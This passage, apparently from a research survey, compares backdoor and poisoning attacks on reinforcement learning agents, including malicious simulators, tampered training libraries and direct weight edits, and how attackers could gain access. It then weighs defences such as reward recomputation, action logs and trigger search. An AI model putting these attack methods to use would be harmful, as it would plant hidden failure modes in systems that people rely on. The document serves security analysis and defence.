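The UNIDOOR paper defined success more strictly, so a looser definition can't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues required the action to be within a distance of 0.05 from the target, while Rathbun and colleagues allowed each part of the action to be off by 0.2. The simulators, triggers, target actions and rewards also differed. Ma and colleagues gave +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, no matter how far the action was from the target. They also replaced some actions with the target action plus a little random noise.

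These results make it hard to conclude that attacks on rewards fail when actions are continuous, but they do support a narrower claim, that Daze does less harm to the agent's ordinary performance. In Ma and colleagues' tests, TrojDRL's rule cut ordinary performance to 44% of the normal range in Hopper and 66% in Half Cheetah. Li and colleagues found drops to 61% and 60%. Daze achieved high success in its own versions of these tasks with little or no loss of ordinary performance. UNIDOOR, which adjusts the false reward during training, came closer to Daze, with 85% success and 82% of normal performance in Hopper, and 97% and 84% in Half Cheetah. Rathbun and colleagues cite UNIDOOR but did not test Daze against it.

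### What the poisoning rate leaves out

Comparing attacks at the same poisoning rate is not entirely fair, because the rate leaves out Daze's random steps. With those steps included, Daze interfered with about 3% of training in Half Cheetah and 3.3% in Intersection, where its stated rate was 1%. In the Atari games, the total stayed below 0.6%.

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that this gives Daze a higher effective rate. They say that raising the rate for the other attacks didn't help, and often lowered benign returns a lot while attack success stayed similar or fell. Their claim is plausible given what happened to TrojDRL in Highway Merge, but they give no numbers for the continuous tasks, where Daze's extra interference was largest.

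Counting altered steps would still not make the attacks comparable, because a random action can knock a robot over, while an edited reward changes one recorded number and leaves the rest of the episode unchanged.

The choice of settings can also favour one side. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues tried two reward sizes for each attack and reported the better result. For the Daze study, they say they chose settings that maximised each attack's performance. Tuning every attack is more generous to the rivals than using default values. But an attack is meant both to succeed and to preserve the agent's ordinary performance, so the better result depends on which aim takes priority. For TrojDRL in Car Racing, they picked the reward size with the higher attack success, although the agent lost most of its ordinary performance.

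### Results from other groups

The SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze papers share three authors, and in each paper the new attack does best or nearly best. The authors have released their code, and when they report weak results for Daze's rivals in continuous tasks, they acknowledge that better versions are needed. But the three comparisons do not independently confirm one another, especially if some figures are reused from one paper to the next.

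Ma and colleagues compared five rules for setting false rewards across 11 tasks. They took only the reward rule from each earlier attack so that differences in access would not affect the results. When the attacker planted one backdoor, UNIDOOR's adaptive rule succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 58% for TrojDRL's rule and 30% for BadRL's. Ordinary performance averaged 94% for UNIDOOR, 91% for TrojDRL and 98% for BadRL.

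The gap between 30% and 85% comes from the choice of reward rule alone. It is as wide as many gaps between attacks with different access, so a result for one attack is weak evidence about other attackers with the same access. UNIDOOR's lead also depends on the test. When the attacker planted several backdoors at once, UNIDOOR's success rate fell to 68%, while a simpler rule that adds 10 to the reward for the target action reached 66%. The simpler rule did more harm to ordinary performance, which was 83%, compared with 96% for UNIDOOR.

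Li and colleagues used similar write access but optimized the trigger. Their attack, TooBadRL, changes observations and rewards and sometimes forces the target action. It estimates which part of the observation most affects the policy, then searches for the value there that best produces the target action. Across nine tasks with PPO, its success rate averaged 94%, compared with 84% for UNIDOOR, 80% for BadRL and 77% for TrojDRL. Ordinary performance was about 90% for both TooBadRL and UNIDOOR.

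Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the choice of trigger, but the attacker may also need more read access. The search follows gradients through the policy network, which requires the victim's weights or a good substitute. But they assume in their threat model that the attacker does not know the network's structure.

Their paper also partly retests UNIDOOR, though one author worked on both papers. On seven of the nine tasks, UNIDOOR's success rate with PPO was within seven percentage points of the figure in the original UNIDOOR paper. It was 17 points lower in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and 23 points lower in Hopper.

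The results for BadRL agree much less. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% in Half Cheetah and 11% in Hopper, while Li and colleagues measured 70% and 74%. Ma and colleagues used only BadRL's reward rule, whereas Li and colleagues describe a version that also tunes the trigger, so the two groups seem to have tested different attacks under the same name. Neither group tested SleeperNets, Q-Incept or Daze, so their results can't be used to check how those three rank.

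The victim's algorithm can matter more than any of these choices. When Li and colleagues switched from PPO to A2C, an algorithm closely related to the A3C that TrojDRL first targeted, their own attack's average success rate fell from 94% to 63%. Ordinary performance fell from 90% to 69%. That drop in success is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the four attacks under PPO. (These averages come from the individual results, because some of the paper's printed averages for Half Cheetah are wrong.)

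## How an attacker could obtain each kind of access, and what would stop it

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave themselves the access that the attack required. A real attacker would have to obtain it, and the signals they could tamper with would depend on how they did so. Someone who publishes a simulator can tamper with the actions executed in it, but may not have access to rewards. An employee who maintains the reward code has that access, but may be unable to change the executed actions.

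### Who can reach which signal

Someone who can put an object in front of a camera controls part of the observation. This is usually possible only after training, because the robots in recent backdoor experiments learned in simulation. An outsider could reach training observations if the agent learned from live streets or markets, as in the examples Lu and colleagues give for their messages. Access to training observations alone would probably not be enough to plant a backdoor. Foley and colleagues planted one by changing only observations, but their attacker had to read the victim's weights throughout training.

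A simulator developer gains access when the victim installs the software. Rathbun and colleagues describe a developer who builds an accurate simulator, then adds the attack before releasing it. The developer controls observations and executed actions in every training run without breaking into the victim's computer, but doesn't know in advance who will install the simulator or what task they will set.

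This description may understate the danger. A simulator that runs inside the training program, as an ordinary Python package does, has the same permissions as the rest of that program, so no technical barrier limits it to receiving actions and returning states. Rathbun and colleagues impose that limit on their attacker, which makes their result more striking, but victims can rely on the limit only if they enforce it.

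They also name cloud providers as possible attackers. A provider that only hosts the simulator has about the same access as the simulator's developer. A provider that runs the whole training job can in principle read and change everything, much like the malicious developer in BackdooRL.

SleeperNets, published by Rathbun and colleagues in 2024, assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server or desktop computer on which the agent trains. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* calls such assumptions impractical, because the intruder would have to enter a secured system, work out how private code operates and change data in memory without anyone noticing. The objection is weaker when the victim uses public training code, which an attacker could study in advance. For example, Rathbun and colleagues ran the Daze experiments with CleanRL, a public collection of learning algorithms, and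 kept most of its default settings.

An employee may not need to break in. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) consider a malicious employee who can alter the training environment and the reward function. In their example, the employee adjusts a driving agent's rewards so that it ignores stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. An insider also usually knows the task, unlike an outside simulator developer.

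| Position | Signals within reach | Published attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Person near the deployed agent | Part of the observation, after training | None, but this person can show the trigger |
| Simulator developer | Observation and executed action, plus the reward if the simulator computes it | Daze, and weak TrojDRL if the simulator computes the reward |
| Provider that runs the training | Potentially everything | Any |
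| Intruder on the training machine | Live and stored data, depending on permissions | TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept |
| Employee | Whatever the job covers | Depends on the job |

### Four scenarios from UNIDOOR

Ma and colleagues describe four kinds of attacker who might use UNIDOOR:

- An agent provider sells products such as drones or vehicles and adds the backdoor before release or in an update. The provider has full control of training and complete knowledge of it.
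- An internal employee can change observations and stored transitions, and knows the algorithm, the network, the settings and the training schedule.
- An outside contractor trains the agent for a victim who lacks the expertise or computing power. The contractor can change the same data as the employee but, in this account, knows none of those details.
- An agent sharer downloads a trained agent from a public platform, trains it further to add the backdoor, and uploads it again. The sharer controls the new training but doesn't know the original algorithm or settings.

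None of these attackers has to break into a computer. The contractor scenario is the least convincing, because someone training an agent would normally know which algorithm they were running and may well have chosen it. It makes more sense as a limiting case, showing that UNIDOOR doesn't require that knowledge.

For the agent sharer, the difficulty is technical. Ma and colleagues found that UNIDOOR worked less well on agents that had already finished training, and suggest that this is because such networks have lost some of their ability to learn. The sharer does have an advantage in setting the upper bound on the agent's normal score that UNIDOOR requires, because they can test the downloaded agent and use its average score.

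### Why the estimate of outer-loop access changed

Rathbun and colleagues wrote when they introduced SleeperNets in 2024 that outer-loop attacks need the same access to training as inner-loop attacks, and they repeated this in 2025. In their 2026 Daze paper, however, they wrote that outer-loop attacks often require malware with access to the memory of the victim's machine.

These attacks assume different starting access. The SleeperNets attacker is already on the training machine, where it can change a reward as it arrives or after the episode, so waiting until the episode ends requires no extra access. The Q-Incept paper adopts the same threat model and adds that the attacker can't alter the simulator's source code. In Daze, the attacker controls only the simulator. It can act during the episode, but the finished record is in another program, so editing it would require separate access.

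Each statement is right about the attacker it describes. The 2024 paper compares two attacks by the same intruder, whereas the 2026 paper compares an intruder with a software developer. Neither comparison supports a general rule, because an attacker's access depends on which program holds each signal. TrojDRL is an inner-loop attack, but MuJoCo's developer can't carry it out because they can't change the rewards. An outer-loop attacker doesn't need malware that searches memory if they wrote the component that stores the data or are an employee with permission to edit it.

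UNIDOOR shows that an attack may need both kinds of access. Ma and colleagues say the attack can poison transitions either live or in the replay buffer. But it also adjusts the false reward according to how often the agent currently obeys the trigger. To measure that, the attacker has to show the agent the trigger while the agent is acting, which they can't do with access only to stored data.

### A tampered component and an edited model

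*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* introduces two attacks that reach the victim through downloaded software or models. In the first, TrojanentRL, the victim installs a training library that appears normal but contains an altered rollout buffer, the component that stores each batch of training data. The altered buffer checks each game image for a white patch in the corner and changes the data under conditions the attacker has set. The agent then learns the backdoor during the victim's own training run.

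The paper presents this as a large reduction in the access an attacker needs. That is a fair description of how the attacker gets in, but a tampered rollout buffer has at least as much write access as SleeperNets, because it handles observations, actions and rewards. The paper is also inconsistent about which signals TrojanentRL changes. According to the text, the attack alters observations and rewards but doesn't alter actions directly, while a comparison table lists actions too.

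In tests on six Atari games, TrojanentRL agents took the target action at least 96% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% of the time in Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. TrojDRL had similar results in the same tests, with a 27% success rate in Breakout. Kiourti and colleagues had originally reported 99% to 100%, so the low figures may reflect the test conditions more than the attacks.

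TrojanentRL's main advantage is that if the victim discovers the backdoor and trains a new agent with the same buffer, the new agent learns the backdoor too. The paper therefore describes the attack as robust against every defence that relies on retraining. The experiments don't test this claim, which assumes that the victim keeps the tampered buffer. A victim who reinstalled the library from a trusted copy before retraining would remove it.

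The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits a finished network without changing any training signals. The attacker selects one neuron in each layer of a trained PPO agent. They edit the first neuron to respond only to the trigger's pixels, and the others to pass that signal on and push the output toward the target action. This takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training data. For the attack to work, the victim must then download the edited agent instead of the original.

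When the trigger was present, InfrectroRL agents took the target action at least 99% of the time in all six games. They kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance without it. The paper also proves a bound meant to limit the loss of normal performance, but the proof assumes a network with one hidden layer and continuous actions, whereas Atari agents choose from a fixed list of actions.

The researchers also tested InfrectroRL against BIRD and SHINE, two defences that try to recover the trigger and then adjust the agent's weights. After either defence, agents poisoned by TrojDRL averaged 20 to 21 points in Pong, where 21 is the maximum, but InfrectroRL agents still averaged about −20. The SHINE results deserve some caution because Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) report in *Plan2Cleanse* that they could not reproduce SHINE's published performance, even after corresponding with its first author.

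InfrectroRL makes some of the more elaborate threat models look less likely. An intruder who can reach the training data may also be able to reach the saved model, and editing the model is quicker than poisoning a training run. Checks on the training data also can't detect the edit.

### Compromises outside the laboratory

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) cites three cases, two of them real compromises, to show that attacks through the software supply chain are feasible.

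In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package of the same name from its own index. The installer gave PyPI priority, so some people who installed the nightly version of PyTorch received the malicious package.

The other compromise, disclosed in 2024 as CVE-2024-3094, was a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. It could have let an attacker run code remotely on affected computers.

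The third case, AIJacking, involves renamed accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An attacker could register an abandoned name and supply their own files to programs that still used it. The paper describes this as a vulnerability and doesn't identify a victim.

All three cases are general software security problems, and none involved a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent. The torchtriton case shows that malicious code can reach machine-learning users through a package they trust. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would still have to choose a trigger and a target action that suit the victim's task, possibly without knowing what that task is. Daze, TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL demonstrate in the laboratory what an attacker might do after gaining access.

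### Getting the trigger in front of the agent

Access to training is useless to an attacker who can't later show the agent the trigger, and many published triggers would be hard to deliver. Only someone with access to the game's video output could add TrojDRL's grey square to the corner of the image. In CartPole, one of Ma and colleagues' triggers sets the cart's recorded velocity to 100, which nobody could achieve by pushing the cart. In Daze's MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra input that a normal robot wouldn't have. An attacker who can write directly to a deployed agent's inputs may be able to disrupt it without a backdoor.

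*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports a test of triggers that someone could place by hand. The researchers put a printed patch on the floor in front of a TurtleBot3 robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The patch changed the robot's camera image but not its laser scanner's 36 distance readings, which varied as the robot moved.

The researchers trained the agents in simulation, with the trigger in 5% of training steps, and then ran them on the physical robot. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without the trigger and how often it carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger was present. DGBA is the paper's own attack.

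| Attack | PPO: reached goal | PPO: attack success | TRPO: reached goal | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which succeeded every time in its original simulated tests, did worst on the robot. The researchers attribute such failures to the distance readings, which differ each time the agent sees the patch. DGBA trains the agent on many variations of the patch and simulates changes in lighting and viewpoint. Its success rate against PPO was 83.5%, compared with 43.4% when it used a single fixed patch and 56.7% without the simulated changes.

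This last result suggests that differences between simulated and real camera images were also part of the problem. The older attacks may have had a further disadvantage, because all three depend on changing rewards. The paper's threat model rules this out, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they kept that ability. DGBA instead changes the learning algorithm. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which attack is best, but it shows that an attack can work well in simulation and still fail on a physical robot.

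The Daze robot trials took place in more favourable conditions than a real attacker could expect. Rathbun and colleagues made the simulated and real rooms almost identical in size and surrounded both with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. A developer who releases a general-purpose simulator doesn't know where the victim's robot will operate and can't match the simulation to that place as closely.

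### Matching checks to access

A victim can choose checks according to which signals an attacker might change. Researchers have tested few of these checks directly. In the table, "inferred" means the check follows from how the attacks work, but the studies discussed here don't test it.

| Check | What it should expose | What it would miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rewards outside the task's range | TrojDRL and SleeperNets when their false rewards are large | Q-Incept, Daze | Proposed and partly tested |
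| Recompute rewards independently | False rewards, including those within the normal range | Daze | Inferred from a general suggestion |
| Compare chosen, executed and recorded actions | Strong TrojDRL, Q-Incept | Weak TrojDRL, SleeperNets | Inferred |
| Repeat stored steps in a trusted simulator | Daze | Attacks that change only rewards | Inferred |
| Inspect the simulator's code | Daze | Well-hidden malicious code | Recommended, not tested |
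| Isolate the simulator from the training program | Nothing, but it blocks access to rewards and stored data | Daze | Inferred |
| Verify where libraries and models came from | TrojanentRL, InfrectroRL | Tampering by the original supplier | Recommended, not tested |

In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues described a simple check that flags any reward outside the range the task can produce, such as the −9 that SleeperNets would set at Start when the trigger is present. If the victim knows the true range, the check never flags an unaltered reward.

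If the victim checks rewards only when they arrive, an outer-loop attacker can still change them in storage. A second check just before the algorithm learns from the data would catch those changes.

Recomputing each reward is a stricter test. A victim who recalculated the reward for the step from Start to Prosper would get 0 and notice that Q-Incept had raised it to 1. In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that tampered rewards are relatively easy to detect because a reward is a single number and usually deterministic. The test works only if the victim uses code and states that the attacker can't alter.

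A victim could detect Q-Incept by comparing the executed actions with the recorded ones, but this would miss strong TrojDRL, in which the two are always the same. Comparing the recorded actions with those the policy chose would expose both attacks but miss Daze, which changes only the executed action. The victim therefore needs a log of the chosen, executed and recorded actions, protected from later editing. Even this log might not reveal Daze, because the executed action can be observed only inside the simulator.

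The victim wouldn't have to compare every record. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Q-Incept typically relabels about 0.15% of all training records. The chance that a random sample of 2,000 records includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{2000} \approx 95\%$$

The action probabilities that PPO stores can also be used to check for tampering. Before the first update on a new batch, the policy is still the one that collected the data, so recalculating a probability from the stored observation and action should give the same value. If someone has since added a trigger to the observation or replaced the action, the values will usually differ. An attacker who can also rewrite the stored probabilities could avoid detection.

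To detect Daze, the victim has to test the simulator itself. It could set a second, trusted simulator to a stored state, apply the recorded action and compare the results. In Half Cheetah, Daze showed the trigger or executed random actions in about 3% of steps, so a random sample of 100 steps would include at least one such step about 95% of the time.

Comparing two simulators to detect an attack can raise false alarms, because simulators rarely agree exactly and developers often add random disturbances to observations and actions so that the trained policy copes better with real hardware. Rathbun and colleagues expect attacks to be hard to distinguish from these disturbances, particularly when hundreds or thousands of simulations run in parallel.

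As an immediate precaution, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the victim can inspect, but warn that inspection can fail. The victim also has to make sure they run the same code they inspected.

Isolating the simulator wouldn't stop Daze, which needs only to receive actions and return states, but it would stop a malicious simulator from changing rewards or stored data. Similar limits can apply to employees, since someone who maintains the reward code doesn't need permission to edit stored transitions or the finished model.

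Further training is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested directly. Ma and colleagues continued to train backdoored agents for 1 million steps in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum. Ordinary performance barely changed and the attack success rate gradually fell, but the backdoor did not disappear completely. They also tried super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly adjusts the learning rate and works better than ordinary fine-tuning against backdoors in other kinds of neural network. This method severely damaged the agents' ordinary performance.

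### When the only data come from the attacker

Many defences learn what normal data look like and then flag anything that differs. Vyas and colleagues tested one in 2024 on an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and trained simple classifiers to flag unusual patterns.

The classifiers detected up to 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of normal episodes. In practice, most alarms could still be false. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 97% of alarms would be false.

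Vyas and colleagues assume that the defender has the unmodified environment, but a victim who trained in a malicious simulator may not. If the simulator adds the trigger to 1% of steps, as Daze did in its robot tasks, a 100-step episode has a 63% chance of containing it. A classifier trained on those episodes would learn to treat the trigger as normal.

Rathbun and colleagues conclude that a defender facing Daze can't obtain clean data. That is true if the malicious simulator is the only source of data. A victim who also has a physical robot or an older, trusted simulator could collect clean data there, though probably more slowly. Attackers have defeated some published defences by adapting their triggers, even when the defender had clean data.

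### Searching for the trigger

Chen and colleagues designed Plan2Cleanse for a defender who has no clean data and can't see the agent's weights. The defender must be able to run the agent in a simulator. Plan2Cleanse searches for inputs that make the agent fail, as follows:

1. It simulates how the agent responds to something an attacker might do, such as a series of moves by an opponent or a patch on the screen.
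2. It scores each attempt by how much reward the agent loses.
3. It concentrates on variations of the most damaging attempts, while still trying some at random.
4. It replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably cause the failure.
5. Once the agent is in use, it watches for inputs close to a confirmed trigger. When it finds one, it simulates several possible actions a few steps ahead and chooses the best.

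The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores possible sequences of moves, concentrating on the promising ones. Chen and colleagues compared it with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a separate agent to look for triggers. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. Ant and Humanoid are contests between simulated bodies. The last row is a simulated mobile phone network with a backdoor that seldom responds to its trigger.

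| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% |
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| Phone network | 73.5% | 12.1% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in normally trained agents, but it was less consistent at preventing harm. With the trigger present, backdoored Humanoid agents won 34.7% of their contests without protection and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. Normal agents won only 47.0%, so some of the improvement probably came from planning ahead rather than from countering the backdoor. In Ant, agents won 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse. In Breakout, Plan2Cleanse raised the average score under attack from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 when the trigger was absent.

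Protection also takes computing time. Each replacement action required about 2,000 simulated steps in Ant and Humanoid and 600 in Breakout. In the phone network, each required only 50 steps and took about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that system.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. It could also miss a backdoor whose target action is usually harmless, because it normally looks for lost reward unless the defender specifies another sign of failure.

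Plan2Cleanse also depends on the simulator to show the damage a trigger causes. A malicious simulator like Daze's would hide that damage whenever the simulator itself showed the trigger. Chen and colleagues allow for a poisoned environment, but their main experiments don't include such a simulator. A defender who added candidate triggers from outside the simulator might still see the agent fail, but searching in an independently developed simulator would be safer.
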